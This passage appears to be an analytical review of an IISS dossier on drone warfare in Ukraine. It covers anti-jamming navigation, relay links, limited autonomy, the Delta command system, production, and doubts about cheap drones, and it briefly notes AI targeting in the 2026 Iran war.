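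Navigation has improved in two ways. Russia fitted its Shahed-type drones with antennas that detect the direction of a jamming signal and filter it out. The early versions had four elements, and after Ukraine made some progress against them, Russia began to use Chinese antennas with 16. Other drones navigate with software that compares the camera's view with stored images of the ground. Cruise missiles have done something similar for decades, but better hardware and software have made it practical on small, cheap aircraft. It still works less well when a drone flies low or when the terrain no longer matches the images.

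Both sides protect the radio link by flying relay drones that pass the signal on to other drones. Ukraine has put Starlink satellite terminals on heavy multicopters such as the Nemesis, whose range now depends on the battery instead of the operator's line of sight. Russia tried the same on at least one Shahed but does not seem to have adopted it widely. Some long-range attack drones carry SIM cards and connect to the enemy's mobile phone network, though it is unclear whether they use it only to estimate their position or also to send back video.

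Most of these techniques keep a person in control. Visual navigation makes a drone more autonomous only in finding its way. In 2021 Barrie and colleagues explained why armed forces did not trust software to choose targets. Jamming has since given those forces a strong reason to try, because a drone that can finish its attack alone no longer needs a link to its operator. So far the dossier's evidence that drones are finishing attacks alone consists largely of claims without confirmed technical details.

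Ukrainian officials told the IISS in 2024 that autonomous swarms were unlikely soon because of software and hardware problems. Since then, Russia has reportedly put Chinese-made modems into its Geran-2 attack drones and Gerbera decoys, which would let them relay signals and possibly communicate with one another. In one incident, several V2U loitering munitions circled together before they attacked. The wreckage had brightly coloured markings on the wings, which may have helped the drones see one another and keep apart. This would be a crude form of coordination, but a single incident is weak evidence for it. The officials' assessment is also two years old and may be out of date.

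Delta, Ukraine's command system, may be the most important software in the dossier. It shows friendly and enemy positions on a digital map in near-real time, drawing on drones, satellites, foreign governments, front-line observers and vetted reports from civilians. It also includes a messaging service and live video, and soldiers can open it in an ordinary web browser. Because junior commanders see much of what their superiors see, they can make their own decisions faster. Delta shows that a state can speed up decisions by sharing information more widely, although in 2018 the institute expected the pressure for speed to push states towards automating them.

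### Cheap drones and their limits

Ukraine's production target for 2025 was 4.5 million drones, according to a Forbes article cited in the dossier. Only about 10% of the companies now making UAVs in Ukraine worked in that or a related field before 2022. Start-ups, volunteers, state bodies and established firms all design drones there, which leads to quick innovation but uneven quality. Russia's more centralised industry can expand production faster and keep to common standards. Ukrainians think the Russian system holds back new ideas, but Russia can often copy Ukraine's. Both countries depend on foreign electronics, motors and batteries.

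Small drones go out of date quickly. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, can take new software until the hardware reaches its limit, and then the army replaces the model. Large one-way attack UAVs are more like traditional weapons, because engineers can upgrade a design and keep it in service. A yearly inventory could track these larger UAVs, but an FPV model might enter and leave service between two editions.

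*The Military Balance*'s rules work best for medium-altitude aircraft like the TB2, which have mattered less in Ukraine because air defences can reach them. This is consistent with what Barrie and colleagues concluded in 2021 from wars against weaker opponents.

The dossier also records strong doubts about the cheap drones. Videos of FPV drones destroying tanks spread widely, while misses mostly go unseen. Pilots complain of low hit rates, small warheads, bad weather and jamming, and say that accurate artillery, when they can get it, would often be faster, cheaper and more effective. Officials who run long-range attacks compare their drones unfavourably with cruise missiles, because few of the drones get through and those that do cannot destroy hardened targets. Very little verified public data exists on what the attacks cost and achieve, so neither enthusiasts nor sceptics can prove their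 case.

Some analysts hold that drones have frozen the front, as machine guns and artillery did in the First World War, because troops can no longer gather unseen. Drones are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the use of small drones grew rapidly only after both armies had fortified their lines. Ukraine's surprise advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 also showed that troops could still advance despite heavy drone use, although Ukraine later lost the ground.

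A comparison of Ukraine with Israel suggests that the role of small drones depends heavily on the rest of an armed force. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used them against Russian bombers in place of crewed aircraft, which could not reach the targets. A few weeks later, in the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, Israel used similar drones against Iran's air defences to clear the way for its crewed aircraft.

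### The war on Iran

The 2026 edition appeared on 24 February, four days before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. It covers the fighting of June 2025 but could not cover the new war or the use of AI to choose targets in it.

In the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*, the institute's journal, Nathan Orlando discusses AI in warfare and examines how human judgement has helped to avert the use of nuclear weapons. Anwar Mhajne argues that AI in combat can make human biases look neutral and so push moral judgement aside. Emile Hokayem writes separately about the war on Iran. The publisher's summary does not mention AI targeting in Iran. Articles in *Survival* give their authors' views, whereas *The Military Balance* gives the institute's assessment. The first edition of *The Military Balance* that can include the war is due in February 2027.
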